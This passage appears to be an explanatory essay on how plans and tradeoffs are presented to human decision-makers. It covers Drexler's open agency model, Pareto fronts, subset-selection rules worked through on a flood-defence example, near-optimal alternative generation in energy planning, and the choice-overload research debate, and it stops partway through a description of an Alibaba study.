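# Presenting Alternative Plans and Tradeoffs to Human Decision-Makers

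## Why a person is shown several plans, and what a tradeoff is

People who approve plans rarely draw them up. A town council votes on flood defences that engineers designed, and a minister reads a one-page memo in which officials have summarized months of work. Someone has already decided which courses of action the memo includes, in what order and in what words. A *plan*, or option, is one complete course of action that the person can approve. The plans shown together are the *choice set*, and the person or system that selects and arranges them is the *presenter*. Psychologists and behavioural economists study how the presenter's decisions change what people choose. Researchers in multi-objective optimization, the branch of mathematics that deals with several goals at once, study how to compute the plans and search among them.

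The subject matters more now that AI systems can produce many plans, and some proposals for safe AI depend on a person choosing among them. The clearest example is Eric Drexler's open agency model, which he proposed at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI as an alternative to picturing advanced AI as a single agent with its own goals. In this model, a person gives a goal to several generative models (systems that, like today's chatbots, produce varied outputs on request), which return varied plans. Other systems criticise and compare the plans. Once someone has selected a plan, separate task-oriented systems carry it out in small steps, under schedules and budgets, and the results of monitoring guide the next revision. Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* explicitly states that humans select the plan, with advice from AI systems that point out problems and clarify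 tradeoffs.

These are roles, not machines, and very capable models could fill any of them. Drexler expects safety to come from separating the roles. A plan that a model has to write out can be inspected, most proposals are routinely discarded, and a poor explanation is a good reason to reject a plan. His small-scale example is travel planning, where the system's only action is making the reservations.

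Both essays cover how the person chooses only briefly. This gap matters because a good part of the human control lies in that choice. If the order of the list affects which plan the person picks, whoever sets the order has some of the control that the design was meant to give the person. A small version of this arrangement is already in use. Anthropic's documentation has Claude offer the user two to four options when a task has several valid approaches, and LangChain's *ASK USER TOOL DESCRIPTION* contains a similar instruction for coding agents.

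### Why one plan is not enough

No planning system knows everything a person cares about, or how much, so none can reliably compute the best plan and show only that one. Brill, Chang and Hopkins described the consequences for public-sector planning in 1982, in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*. Some issues that matter are missing from the mathematical model because they are qualitative, not yet known, or not revealed by the decision-makers. The model also often has many solutions that score almost the same on the issues it includes but prescribe drastically different actions. Some of these solutions may be much better than others on the issues it omits. Brill, Chang and Hopkins therefore wanted models to produce a small number of plans, all good on the modelled issues and all very different from one another.

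Energy planners have the same problem today. In *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*, Lombardi and Pfenninger (2024) object that minimising cost hides many designs of about the same cost that the people affected may prefer.

*Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders* (Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues, 2025) examined whether residents of Longyearbyen, an Arctic town on Svalbard, would prefer plans other than the cheapest. The town has closed its coal plant and now burns diesel. The researchers computed 56,050 workable energy systems for it. Then 126 residents, about 5% of the population, used sliders to set the investment in wind, solar, heat storage, hydrogen and imported green fuels. The sliders allowed only combinations that would keep the town supplied. Most residents put considerable money into solar power and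 hydrogen storage, neither of which is cost-effective in the cheapest design. Afterwards, 57% said they had pursued three or more priorities at once, and emissions were the most common priority. These choices are decent evidence that the residents did not want the cheapest plan, though they only weakly indicate what residents would really pay, since moving a slider costs nothing.

Asking a person to choose serves two purposes. First, the person can supply information the system lacks. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher whose AI agent finds a correct aquarium price for a school trip but wrongly assumes that every pupil lives in the state. Second, a person or a public has then authorised the decision and can answer for it. Vågerö and colleagues argue that taking part gives legitimacy to an energy transition, but their study also shows how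 a presenter can limit that legitimacy. Some residents wanted to go back to coal, build a nuclear plant or use less energy, and the sliders offered none of these. The researchers left out coal because of national climate targets and nuclear because reactors were too big for the town, but residents still could not approve plans they were not shown.

### Six flood plans

Suppose a town council has to protect a river district, and its engineers have worked out six plans.

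| Plan | Cost (millions) | Homes protected | Years to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 400 | 1 |
| B | 35 | 700 | 2 |
| C | 50 | 900 | 4 |
| D | 80 | 1000 | 6 |
| E | 55 | 850 | 5 |
| F | 30 | 500 | 3 |

Cost, homes protected and years to finish are the *attributes* on which the council compares the plans. (An attribute that an optimizer works on is usually called an *objective*.) A *tradeoff* is what the council must give up on one attribute to gain on another. Going from A to B protects 300 more homes, but adds 15 million to the cost and a year to the schedule. Going from B to C protects another 200 homes and adds another 15 million and two years. Going from C to D protects the last 100 and adds 30 million and two years. In money alone, each additional home costs 50,000 on the first step, 75,000 on the second and 300,000 on the third.

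One comparison involves no tradeoff at all. C is cheaper than E, protects more homes and finishes sooner. C therefore *dominates* E: it matches or beats E on every attribute and beats it on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of plans that no other available plan dominates. Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, a paper on a chat interface for problems of this kind, gives the standard formal version. Turn every attribute round so that higher is better, and write $z_i(x)$ for the value of plan $x$ on attribute $i$. A plan $x^*$ is efficient, and so belongs to the front, if there is no available plan $x$ with

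$$z_i(x) \ge z_i(x^*) \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad z_j(x) > z_j(x^*) \text{ for at least one } j.$$

In the flood example, the front consists of A, B, C, D and F. F is the least obvious member because it protects 200 fewer homes than B and takes a year longer. It is on the front only because it costs 5 million less than B.

E was easy to eliminate, but the council still has five plans and no ranking, because moving between any two plans on the front means losing something. To rank them, someone must make two judgements that the table doesn't contain: how much money a home is worth, and how many homes it is worth giving up to avoid a year's wait.

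The usual way to write such a judgement down is a *weighted sum*. First put the attributes on a common scale, with 0 for the worst value among the six plans and 1 for the best. B costs 35 million, which is 45 million better than the worst cost; the whole range is 60 million, so B gets 45/60, or 0.75. Then give each attribute a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, multiply each rescaled value $v_i(x)$ by its weight, and add:

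$$S(x) = \sum_i w_i \, v_i(x).$$

| Plan | Cost | Homes | Time | Score, equal weights | Score, 0.6 on homes and 0.2 on each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.80 | **0.68** | 0.61 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.58 | **0.68** |
| D | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| E | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| F | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.39 |

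With equal weights, B scores best, just ahead of A. With a weight of 0.6 on homes, C scores best by a fairly comfortable margin. If the weights on cost and time stay equal, A is best when the weight on homes is below about 0.31, B from about 0.31 to 0.49, C from about 0.49 to 0.73, and D above that. So four of the five plans on the front are each the right choice for some council member.

Equal weights are not neutral, because they fix how much of one objective is worth giving up for another. Lombardi and Pfenninger use them to score designs for Portugal's energy system on five assumed stakeholder preferences, and they acknowledge that this is an assumption. In the flood example, the gaps between the worst and best values are 60 million, 600 homes and five years. Equal weights make these gaps worth the same, so a home is priced at 100,000 and a year at 12 million. A council member who asked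 for equal weights probably wouldn't realize she had agreed to those prices.

The prices also depend on which plans are in the set. Removing D, which comes last under equal weights, lowers the worst cost to 55 million and shifts the scales, so A beats B by 0.67 to 0.64. Ceyhan lists scales and units among the reasons people find numerical weights hard to interpret, even when they are willing to supply them.

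F has a different problem, which is that no set of weights ranks it first. Any weight on homes large enough to put F above A also puts B above F. Yet F is the only plan that works for a council that has 30 million to spend and must protect at least 500 homes. This is an example of a limitation Ceyhan notes, that a weighted sum generally reaches only part of the front.

Dominance holds only for the attributes in the table. In *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979), Brill pointed out that when a model omits something important, the best plan may be among the dominated ones. If C's floodwall cuts through a cemetery and E's goes round it, the council might reasonably want E, but a presenter who deleted E as dominated would have taken that choice away without anyone noticing.

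### How studies judge a presentation

This makes it hard to judge whether a presentation is good. If people with different priorities should pick different plans, an experimenter cannot judge the presentation just by counting how many people pick C.

One solution is to give participants the priorities. If they are told that homes count for 0.6 and the other attributes for 0.2 each, C becomes the known best option. Ceyhan does something similar without people, using a language model as the decision-maker and a hidden value function to score the plans it arrives at. This gives a clear score, but it measures how well someone carries out priorities they were given, and a real council is often still working out its own.

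Counting dominated choices avoids the difficulty because, leaving cemeteries aside, E is a mistake under any positive weights. But the count detects only gross errors, so a presentation could steer every council member to D and still get a perfect score.

A third measure is fit with stated aims. In Longyearbyen, residents named their priorities after submitting a design. Vågerö and colleagues found that, on average, those who named a priority had done better on it than those who had not, except for the price of heat. The median extra cost residents said they would accept over the cheapest system was 15%, but the median design they submitted cost 91% extra. Almost half of them had named electricity prices as a priority. The researchers suggest that some residents may not have expected to pay, since the Norwegian state heavily subsidises the town. Anyone measuring fit has to decide which of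 the two figures to treat as the aim, and their verdict on the presentation will depend on that choice.

The remaining measures are how long the choice took, how much mental effort people report, how satisfied they are, and how often they *defer*, which means they choose none of the plans for now or keep the existing arrangement. For each of these, it isn't obvious whether higher or lower is better. Deferring is sensible if all the plans are poor or a better one is on its way, and a quick decision may mean either that the table was clear or that the person didn't read it.

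Showing people several options can also improve some measures while worsening others. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 48 people judge one question after seeing a single AI-produced analysis with an extreme result, and another question after seeing several analyses. With several, people moved less towards the extreme results, which the researchers count as a reduction in *overreliance*, or accepting an AI output more than its quality or fit warrants. They also took over two minutes longer and reported a heavier mental load, but two-thirds still preferred seeing several analyses. Greater confidence doesn't necessarily mean a better decision either. In *Choice, Uncertainty, and Decision Superiority*, a review of research on giving decision-makers more or less choice, Ward (2023) concludes that more choice raises people's confidence but can also make deciding harder, lower satisfaction and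 lead to worse outcomes.

A presenter can do well on most of these measures by showing less. If the council sees only B, the vote is quick and easy, nobody can pick E, and the members may well be satisfied. But a member who would have given homes a weight of 0.6 has then approved a plan worth 0.61 to her when one worth 0.68 was available, and the scores for time, effort and satisfaction will still be excellent.

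## Choosing a few plans to show from many

Six flood plans fit in one table, but planning software usually produces far more. In *Solution Subset Selection for Final Decision Making in Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization*, Ishibuchi, Pang and Shang (2020) say that one run of a common kind of search algorithm returns hundreds of plans. They also cite a four-objective problem that produced 220,298 plans, none of which dominated another. Nobody will read that many, so the presenter has to pick a *representative subset*, a few plans that stand for the rest.

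The obvious first step is to remove dominated plans. In the flood example this removes only E, and it often removes few plans in bigger problems too, because dominance becomes rarer as the number of attributes grows. The front grows exponentially with the number of attributes even when the values are random, according to *Regret-Minimizing Representative Databases* (Nanongkai, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2010). After this step, every further cut removes a plan that somebody might reasonably want.

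Suppose the council will look at three plans. There are ten ways to choose three from A, B, C, D and F, few enough to check by hand. The calculations below use the rescaled values from the flood example, where 1 is the best value on an attribute and 0 the worst.

### Covering the front by distance

One approach is to make sure that every omitted plan has a similar plan on the list. Tao, Li and colleagues (2009), in *On Representing Skylines by Distance*, treat each plan as a point in space, with one axis per attribute. If $P$ is the front and $K$ is the set shown, they choose the $K$ that minimises

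$$\max_{p \in P \setminus K} \; \min_{q \in K} \; \lVert p - q \rVert,$$

which is the largest distance from any omitted plan to its nearest shown plan. An earlier method had picked the plans that together dominate the most other plans. Tao and colleagues show it failing on a small hotel example, where all three picks come from the same middling cluster and the tourist never sees the expensive hotel by the beach or the cheap ones far from it. A seller could also manipulate that method by adding poor items for a favoured product to dominate, as Nanongkai and colleagues point out.

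For the flood plans, the distance rule picks C, D and F. F is the nearest shown plan to both A, at a distance of 0.46, and B, at 0.40. Every other set of three leaves some plan at least 0.57 from its nearest shown plan. But the list is strange because it leaves out B, the best plan at equal weights, and includes F, which no positive weighted sum ranks first. The rule picks F because it lies between A and B and is close to both. The list is bad for a council member who cares only about speed, because its fastest plan takes three years and A would take one. On the rescaled values, she gets 0.60 instead of 1.00, a loss of 40%.

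Clustering methods can go wrong in the same way. They sort the plans into groups of similar ones and show the most central member of each group. If the grouping minimises the sum of the distances to the central members, the flood plans fall into three groups: D alone, C alone, and A, B and F together. F is the most central of the last three, so the council again sees C, D and F. Minimising a sum also gives extra places to crowded parts of the front, which Tao and colleagues wanted to avoid. If the engineers had drawn up forty small variations on A, the list would favour plans like A.

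Distances also depend on the units. If cost is in millions, homes are counted individually and time is in years, differences in homes outweigh the other differences, and the rule would pick B and one plan from each end.

An odder fault is that improving a plan can get it removed. Boehmer and Wittmann (2025), in *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization*, prove that this can happen under the distance rule and under a rule that keeps the shown plans as far apart as possible. In the flood example, suppose the engineers find a way to build C for 40 million in three years, instead of 50 million in four. C is now closer to B, so B can stand in for it. The best set becomes A, B and D, and the council no longer sees C.

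Boehmer and Wittmann's remedy is *directed coverage*. It counts only the attributes on which the omitted plan is better than the shown one, since a person loses nothing where the shown plan is better. With $v_i$ for the rescaled value on attribute $i$, it minimises

$$\max_{p \in P} \; \min_{q \in K} \; \sum_i \max(v_i(p) - v_i(q),\, 0).$$

Improving a plan that this rule has picked never removes it from the list. For the flood plans, the rule picks A, B and C. D is now missing, but C is worse than D only on homes, by 100 out of a range of 600.

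### Volume, average loss and knees

*Hypervolume subset selection* is popular among people who build optimization algorithms. It fixes a *reference point*, a bad outcome that every plan should beat, and draws a box from that point to each shown plan. It then picks the set whose boxes together fill the most space:

$$\max_{K \subset P,\; |K| = k} \; \text{Volume}\Big(\bigcup_{q \in K} \text{box}(r, q)\Big),$$

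where $r$ is the reference point and $k$ the number of plans to show. The attraction is that a set that dominates another always gets a higher volume, a property that, according to *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020), only measures based on hypervolume have.

The rule's picks depend on where the reference point is. If it combines the worst value on each attribute, A's box has zero volume because A protects the fewest homes. D's box also has zero volume, so the rule picks B, C and F. If the reference point is a tenth of the range further out on every attribute, the rule picks A, B and C instead. Ishibuchi and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they picked nine plans from 500. With the reference point at the worst values, all nine came from the middle of the front, and moving it outwards brought in plans near the edges. They object that a presenter couldn't justify any particular reference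 point to the decision-maker, and that nobody has shown why a large volume should help someone choose.

Their alternative is to minimise an expected loss. Like directed coverage, it ignores attributes on which the shown plan is better, but it averages over all the plans on the front instead of looking at the worst case:

$$\frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \; \min_{q \in K} \sqrt{\sum_i \max(v_i(p) - v_i(q),\, 0)^2}.$$

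This is easy to interpret if each plan on the front is equally likely to be the person's favourite. That is a big assumption, and Ishibuchi and colleagues acknowledge that it favours crowded regions. They also suggest showing the best plan on each attribute alongside the subset, so the person can see the range. In the flood example, the rule picks A, B and C. The best plans on each attribute are A, for cost and speed, and D, for homes, so the council would see four plans and miss only F.

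The expected-loss rule also tends to select *knees*. *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* (2025) gives the usual informal definition of a knee as a plan from which a small improvement on any objective means a large deterioration on at least one other. Among the flood plans, C is closest to a knee, because each additional home protected costs four times as much on the step after C as on the step before it. Some methods search for knees directly and show only those. Ishibuchi and colleagues think people are likely to pick knees, but they offer this as intuition. A list of knees doesn't help a council member who wants every home protected, and some fronts have no clear bend.

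### Limiting the regret

Nanongkai and colleagues start from the person. Someone with weights $w$ would score her favourite plan on the whole front at $\max_{x \in P} S(x)$, using the weighted sum $S$, and her favourite on the shorter list at $\max_{x \in K} S(x)$. Her *regret ratio* is the share she loses:

$$1 - \frac{\max_{x \in K} S(x)}{\max_{x \in P} S(x)}.$$

The presenter doesn't know the decision-maker's weights, so the method picks the set of plans whose largest regret ratio across all non-negative weights is smallest.

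For the flood plans, that set is A, C and D. The person who loses most gives no weight to cost, about 0.42 to homes and about 0.58 to time. She would score B at 0.67, but the best plan shown scores only 0.58 for her, a loss of about 14%. At equal weights the loss is only 2%, because A is nearly as good as B. The worst-case loss is 13.8% for this set and 14.3% for A, B and D, so the method gives hardly any reason to show C rather than B.

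| Rule | Plans shown | Largest loss under linear weights | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | C, D, F | 40% | Someone who cares only about speed |
| Hypervolume, reference point at the worst values | B, C, F | 24% | Someone with 0.71 on cost and 0.29 on time |
| Hypervolume with the reference point further out; directed coverage; expected loss | A, B, C | 17% | Someone who cares only about homes |
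| Maximum regret | A, C, D | 14% | Someone with 0.42 on homes and 0.58 on time |

The regret rule was bound to win this table, because the table scores every rule by the thing that the regret rule minimises. It still has a practical advantage, since the losses stay moderate however many plans the presenter starts with. Nanongkai and colleagues prove that, with $d$ attributes and $k$ plans shown, the largest loss need never exceed

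$$\frac{d-1}{\lfloor (k-d+1)^{1/(d-1)} \rfloor + d - 1}.$$

For three attributes and three plans, this guarantees only 67%, which is very weak, but the losses in the experiments were much lower. The worst loss was at most 1% with two attributes and ten plans shown, and at most 16% with six attributes and twenty plans.

The method's weak point is its use of linear weights. Nanongkai and colleagues use the term "junk point" for a plan that is never the best under any such weights, so F is one. Yet F was the only plan that worked for the council with 30 million to spend and 500 homes to protect. That council could use nothing on a list of A, C and D, while the supposedly worst list, C, D and F, includes the plan it needs.

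Planning for the worst case also lets unlikely priorities strongly influence which plans are shown. Perhaps nobody on the council ignores cost completely, in which case the 14% applies to none of them. *Finding Average Regret Ratio Minimizing Set in Database* (2018) makes this objection and proposes minimising the average regret instead, which requires an estimate of how common different priorities are.

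The percentages also need care, because the regret ratio changes when an attribute's zero point moves, though not when the attribute is multiplied by a constant, as in converting pounds to dollars. The 40% loss for speed assumes that six years is worth nothing. If ten years were worth nothing instead, the same person's loss from the same list would be 22%. Telling a council "three years instead of one" is more honest than giving a percentage.

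### The computing cost, and the lack of tests with people

With two attributes, a computer can quickly find the best subset under the distance and hypervolume rules. With three or more, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to find the exact best set in reasonable time as the number of plans grows. Tao and colleagues prove this for distance, and *Lazy Greedy Hypervolume Subset Selection from Large Candidate Solution Sets* (2020) reports it for hypervolume. *Efficient Algorithms for k-Regret Minimizing Sets* (Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) proves it for a version of the regret rule. Checking every set is impractical because there are about 255 billion ways to pick five plans from 500.

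Finding an approximate answer takes little computation, however. Tao and colleagues start with one plan and keep adding the omitted plan that is furthest from its nearest plan on the list. The largest distance from an omitted plan to the list is then at most twice the smallest possible. Starting from A, this method adds D and then C, with a largest distance of 0.58 instead of 0.46. This approximation of the distance rule happens to give the same set as the regret rule. The match is luck, but it suggests that exact optimization isn't worth much here. The choice of rule has larger effects. Boehmer and Wittmann compared three rules on 19 benchmark problems, and the two older rules typically scored more than 50% worse on directed coverage than the rule designed for it.

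Recent work has mostly focused on speed and scale. *Speeding up Local Search for the Indicator-based Subset Selection Problem* (2025) deals with picking from very large archives of plans, and *PrototypeNAS* (2026) uses hypervolume to choose which neural networks to offer an engineer who is fitting one onto a small chip. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (Liao, Lall and colleagues, 2025) handles data with a hundred or more attributes, but its algorithm barely beat random selection in one test. On artificial data with 100 attributes and no information about the user, the algorithm's list of 20 items had an average regret of 14.3%, compared with 14.8% for a list picked at random. The advantage was far larger on real basketball statistics.

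Hardly any of this research tests the lists on people. Ishibuchi, Nanongkai, Boehmer and their co-authors all score their subsets by calculation. Liao and colleagues had 30 participants compare two systems that ask questions before recommending a car; 18 preferred the new system's recommendation and 8 the older one's. But the comparison left out methods that show one fixed list, so it doesn't show whether a council would choose better from A, C and D or from A, B and C. The same participants marked which attributes they considered when comparing options, and across three datasets more than 80% marked five or fewer, out of as many as 104. If that is typical, a subset that spreads its plans across every attribute uses places to show differences most people will ignore.

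### Plans that score alike but do different things

All the rules so far use only the plans' outcomes, the numbers in the table. Suppose the engineers have two versions of C, a wall along the river and a wider channel upstream, and both cost 50 million, protect 900 homes and take four years. Because their outcomes are identical, showing both would be no better than showing one under any of the three rules that Boehmer and Wittmann study. The council would still want to know about both, because one of them puts a wall between the town and its river.

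A list of plans can vary in outcomes without varying much in actions, and the reverse is also possible. For example, plans to build the same wall at different heights may have well-spread outcomes, while plans with very different actions may offer no tradeoff in their measured outcomes.

*Modelling to generate alternatives*, which Brill, Chang and Hopkins proposed because models omit things people care about, looks for variety in actions. Their original procedure, called hop-skip-jump, works in steps. First find the cheapest plan $x^*$, with cost $f(x^*)$. Then decide how much extra cost is tolerable, say a fraction $\varepsilon$. Every workable plan within that limit is *near-optimal*. Next, list the components $J$ that $x^*$ uses, such as walls or pumps, and solve

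$$\min \sum_{j \in J} x_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) \le (1+\varepsilon)\, f(x^*).$$

Solving this gives a plan that stays within the limit and uses as little as possible of what the first plan used. The analyst then adds the new plan's components to $J$ and repeats the process until the results are no longer very different.

The method can recover plans that a dominance filter removes. Suppose the council wants the cheapest plan that protects at least 850 homes, which is C at 50 million. A 10% allowance raises the limit to 55 million, so E just qualifies. Every rule above discards E at the start because it is dominated, but E is the plan that goes round the cemetery.

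Joseph DeCarolis brought hop-skip-jump to energy models in 2011, according to *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems* (2020), and people now use it most in energy planning. *G-ORACLE* (2026) offers a faster way to explore near-optimal designs and justifies exploring them by citing Trutnevyte's finding that the actual development of a national electricity system strayed far from the cheapest path. Later methods try to map the whole near-optimal region, because a handful of alternatives may miss important ones. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) does this for imported synthetic fuels with a 10% allowance. It computes the region's outer boundary, and because the model is convex, any blend of two workable plans inside it is also workable. Blending suits quantities like megawatts of solar power, but not either-or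 choices like which side of a cemetery a wall goes on.

Someone still has to choose the allowance and decide what counts as different. Lombardi and Pfenninger point out that modellers can't generate every plan, so modellers choose which features to vary without knowing which tradeoffs matter to people. They propose letting stakeholders explore a first batch and using their preferences to guide the search for more. An allowance of 10% may be much too tight, since the median design that residents submitted in Longyearbyen went far beyond it.

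### What an omitted plan costs, and how to disclose it

A person loses nothing when the list leaves out a plan she would not have chosen. Otherwise, she loses the difference in value between that plan and her next choice on the list. A member who gives homes a weight of 0.6 loses nothing when B is missing, because she prefers C. A member with equal weights who sees C, D and F loses 15%. The formulas above omit another loss. A person who is still working out her priorities may learn from a plan she ends up rejecting. For example, seeing that B protects 700 homes in two years might change how long she is willing to wait for C.

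She can't see any of this from the list itself, so the presenter has to tell her. At a minimum, it should state how many plans it started with, how many it is showing and what rule it used to choose them. For the set A, C and D, a note to the council might read: "We compared six plans and show three. We left out E because C is cheaper and faster and protects more homes. We left out B, which protects 700 homes for 35 million in two years, and F, which protects 500 for 30 million in three." With six plans, such a note can describe the omitted ones almost fully, but with 500 it has to summarize.

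The presenter can draw on these methods when deciding what to put in the summary. The best value on each attribute shows the person how far the options extend. The presenter can also describe, in ordinary units, the kind of person the list serves worst: "if you care about homes and speed and not at all about money, there is a better plan for you that we haven't shown". For variety in actions, *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (2019) recommends reporting *must-haves*, which are investments that every near-optimal plan includes, and *must-avoids*, which none of them includes. If a council learns that every affordable plan raises the east embankment, it can stop arguing about the embankment. Tao and colleagues would also let the person point to a shown plan and ask for others like it.

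A summary needs to list separately any plans that the presenter ruled out before any algorithm ran. The sliders in Longyearbyen left out coal and nuclear power, and no measure of regret or distance would have shown this, because those plans were never on the front. A reported worst-case loss of 14% is relative only to the plans somebody chose to generate.

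## When more options make choosing harder

Showing more plans is the simplest way to avoid leaving out one that somebody wanted. The main argument against this is *choice overload*, the idea that adding options can make people less likely to choose at all, worse at choosing, or less satisfied with what they chose. Most of the evidence comes from shopping experiments, and researchers have disagreed about it for 25 years.

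### The jam display

The modern debate began with a paper that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. They set up a tasting table at the entrance of an upscale grocery store, offering either 24 exotic jams or six, and gave everyone who came up to it a coupon for a dollar off. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of those who stopped there bought a jam with the coupon, compared with 30% of those who stopped at the smaller one.

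In another experiment, Iyengar and Lepper let people choose a chocolate from six or 30. People with 30 options enjoyed choosing more but found it harder and more frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 among people with six options. Only 12% of them took a box of chocolates instead of money as payment, compared with 48% of those with six options.

These results attracted attention because most economic models imply that extra options can't make a person worse off, since she can always ignore them. But the jam study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Iyengar and Lepper could not control who stopped at the table, so the 24 jams may have attracted curious people who never meant to buy any. That can hardly explain the whole gap, since the larger display would have had to attract about ten times as many people. The more serious problem is that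 attempts to replicate the result have failed. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, describe a repeat of the jam study with 504 people in an upscale German supermarket, which found practically no difference between six jams and 24. Repeats with chocolates and jelly beans failed too.

### Two readings of the same research

Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd then pooled all the randomised experiments they could find, published or not. The 50 experiments had 5,036 participants and gave 63 comparisons between a small set and a large one. For each comparison, they divided the difference between the two groups, in satisfaction or in how often people chose, by the standard deviation. A positive number means overload. The average was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12, so the extra options had almost no effect on average.

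But the individual results varied far more than chance would explain. Scheibehenne and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.35 around that average. If the effects follow a bell curve, as their model assumes, about three in ten settings have an overload effect above 0.2, and about one in four has an effect at least that large in the opposite direction. The 0.35 estimate probably exaggerates the typical spread, because most of the excess variation disappeared when they removed the six highest and six lowest results.

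The meta-analysis explained some of the variation. People with expertise or clear prior preferences did better with more options. Published studies reported more overload than unpublished ones, by 0.27 on the same scale, which suggests some publication bias. But the meta-analysis found no combination of conditions that reliably produced overload, and the size of the large set made no detectable difference.

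Alexander Chernev and colleagues reached a more favourable verdict in *Choice overload* (2014). They found good evidence for the effect once they took four conditions into account. Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, explain them as follows:

- *Task difficulty* concerns the structure of the decision, such as how much time the person has.
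- *Complexity of the set* concerns the options themselves, for example whether one of them is clearly the best.
- *Preference uncertainty* is how far the person lacks settled preferences or knowledge of the options.
- The *decision goal* is whether she has to choose something or is just looking.

The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because Scheibehenne and colleagues mainly asked what more options do on average, while Chernev and colleagues asked when more options do harm. Several experiments in the 2010 analysis show how the answers can differ. In each, the experimenters compared a small set of options with a large one under two conditions.

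| Options | Set sizes | Effect in one condition | Effect in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolates | 4 and 16 | −0.36 for people with a clear idea of their ideal chocolate | +0.72 for people without one |
| Pencils | 6 and 30 | −0.12 with one attribute described | +0.81 with six |
| MP3 players | 6 and 30 | −0.28 with four attributes described | +0.54 with nine |
| Chocolates | 6 and 30 | +0.08 without time pressure | +1.21 with time pressure |

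The average of the two effects in the first row is only 0.18, which describes neither group. Averaging across such experiments will therefore show little overload, even when some conditions have a lot of it. The sizes of these effects are less reliable than their directions, though, because the time-pressure experiment had 21 people in each condition and journals are more likely to publish studies that find a moderating effect than studies that don't.

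McShane and Böckenholt reanalysed Chernev's dataset in 2018. Zhang and Xu report that this reanalysis also gave strong evidence of overload, but that the known moderators left much of the variation unexplained, so conditions nobody has identified probably matter too.

### Why satisfaction might rise and then fall

Adding an option has a benefit and a drawback, which change at different rates as the number of options grows. Suppose a person's values for the available options are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ options is then worth $n/(n+1)$ on average, which is 0.67 with two options, 0.86 with six and 0.96 with 24. Going from two options to six adds 0.19, but the next 18 together add only 0.10.

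The work of comparing, however, keeps growing as plans are added. Six flood plans with three attributes each give a council 18 figures to read and 15 possible pairs to compare. With 24 plans, there are 72 figures and 276 pairs. People don't compare every pair, and many use shortcuts such as dropping every plan that is over budget, but even a quick scan takes longer with a longer list.

The best options also get closer together as the set grows. In the same example, the average gap between the best and second-best option is 0.14 with six options and 0.04 with 24. This makes it harder to identify the best option and justify picking it. The option she turns down is also more attractive, so she has more to regret, and if she expects that regret, she may put off choosing or never start. Yet the smaller gap also means she loses less by picking the second-best option. A large set may also raise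 her hopes of finding something ideal, so that a good option disappoints her.

Zhang and Xu combine the benefit and the cost in one model. Without the terms for moderators, satisfaction with $n$ options is

$$U(n) = a\,n^{\alpha} - b\,n^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma > \alpha > 0,$$

where $a$ and $b$ set the size of the benefit and the cost. Because $\gamma$ is larger than $\alpha$, the cost eventually outgrows the benefit. If the first few options are worth having, the curve rises to a peak and then falls, which is an *inverted U*. The peak is at

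$$n^* = \left(\frac{a\,\alpha}{b\,\gamma}\right)^{1/(\gamma-\alpha)}.$$

For example, take $a = 4$, $\alpha = 1/2$ and $\gamma = 1$. Someone who finds each option hard to examine, with $b = 1$, is most satisfied with four options. Her satisfaction is 3.8 with six and −4.4 with 24. Someone who knows the subject and needs half the effort, with $b = 0.5$, is most satisfied with 16. Her satisfaction is 6.8 with six options and 7.6 with 24. The same model therefore predicts that a repeat of the jam study would find overload among people like the first and a benefit from more choice among people like the second.

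In Zhang and Xu's account, familiarity with the options moves the peak to the right. People who are browsing instead of buying gain less from choosing well and feel less pressure to do so, which mostly flattens the curve. Time pressure makes the fall after the peak steeper and probably moves the peak to the left.

Zhang and Xu looked for signs of a moving peak in the experiments that Chernev and colleagues had collected. Moving the peak to a larger or smaller set size can turn a gain from extra options into a loss when the sets are near the peak, but it makes little difference when they are far from it. So if different people have different peaks, experiments with set sizes near those peaks should disagree most. If moderators changed only the steepness of the curve, these experiments should agree, with effects close to zero. They also prove, for a broad family of curves, that if satisfaction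 only rose or only fell as options were added, disagreement would not be greatest in the middle range.

They grouped the experiments by the average of the two set sizes. The standard deviation of the effects was 0.25 when the average was five, between 0.96 and 1.74 when it was 10 to 12, and about 0.5 when it was 15 or more. We would expect this pattern if the peak moves. It also helps explain why Scheibehenne and colleagues found no inverted U when they fitted a single curve to all their data, since peaks in different places would average out.

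The evidence is still indirect, because experimenters choose their set sizes and some used mid-range sizes for their sharpest contrasts. The chocolate experiment, for example, used sets of four and 16 options, an average of ten, and was designed to compare people with and without a clear ideal. Zhang and Xu got the same shape when they left out studies one at a time, so no single study produced it, but several such designs together could have.

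### What happened in larger tests

Most of the experiments in these reviews had fewer than a hundred participants. Long, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran the largest direct test of how the number of options affects choice, reported in *The Choice Overload Effect in Online Recommender Systems*. They worked with Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, for two months in 2020. Customers who asked a seller about a product but didn't buy it within five minutes received an automatic message. The researchers varied the number of products in the message from one to four, always showing the original product first. More than 1.6 million people saw a message.

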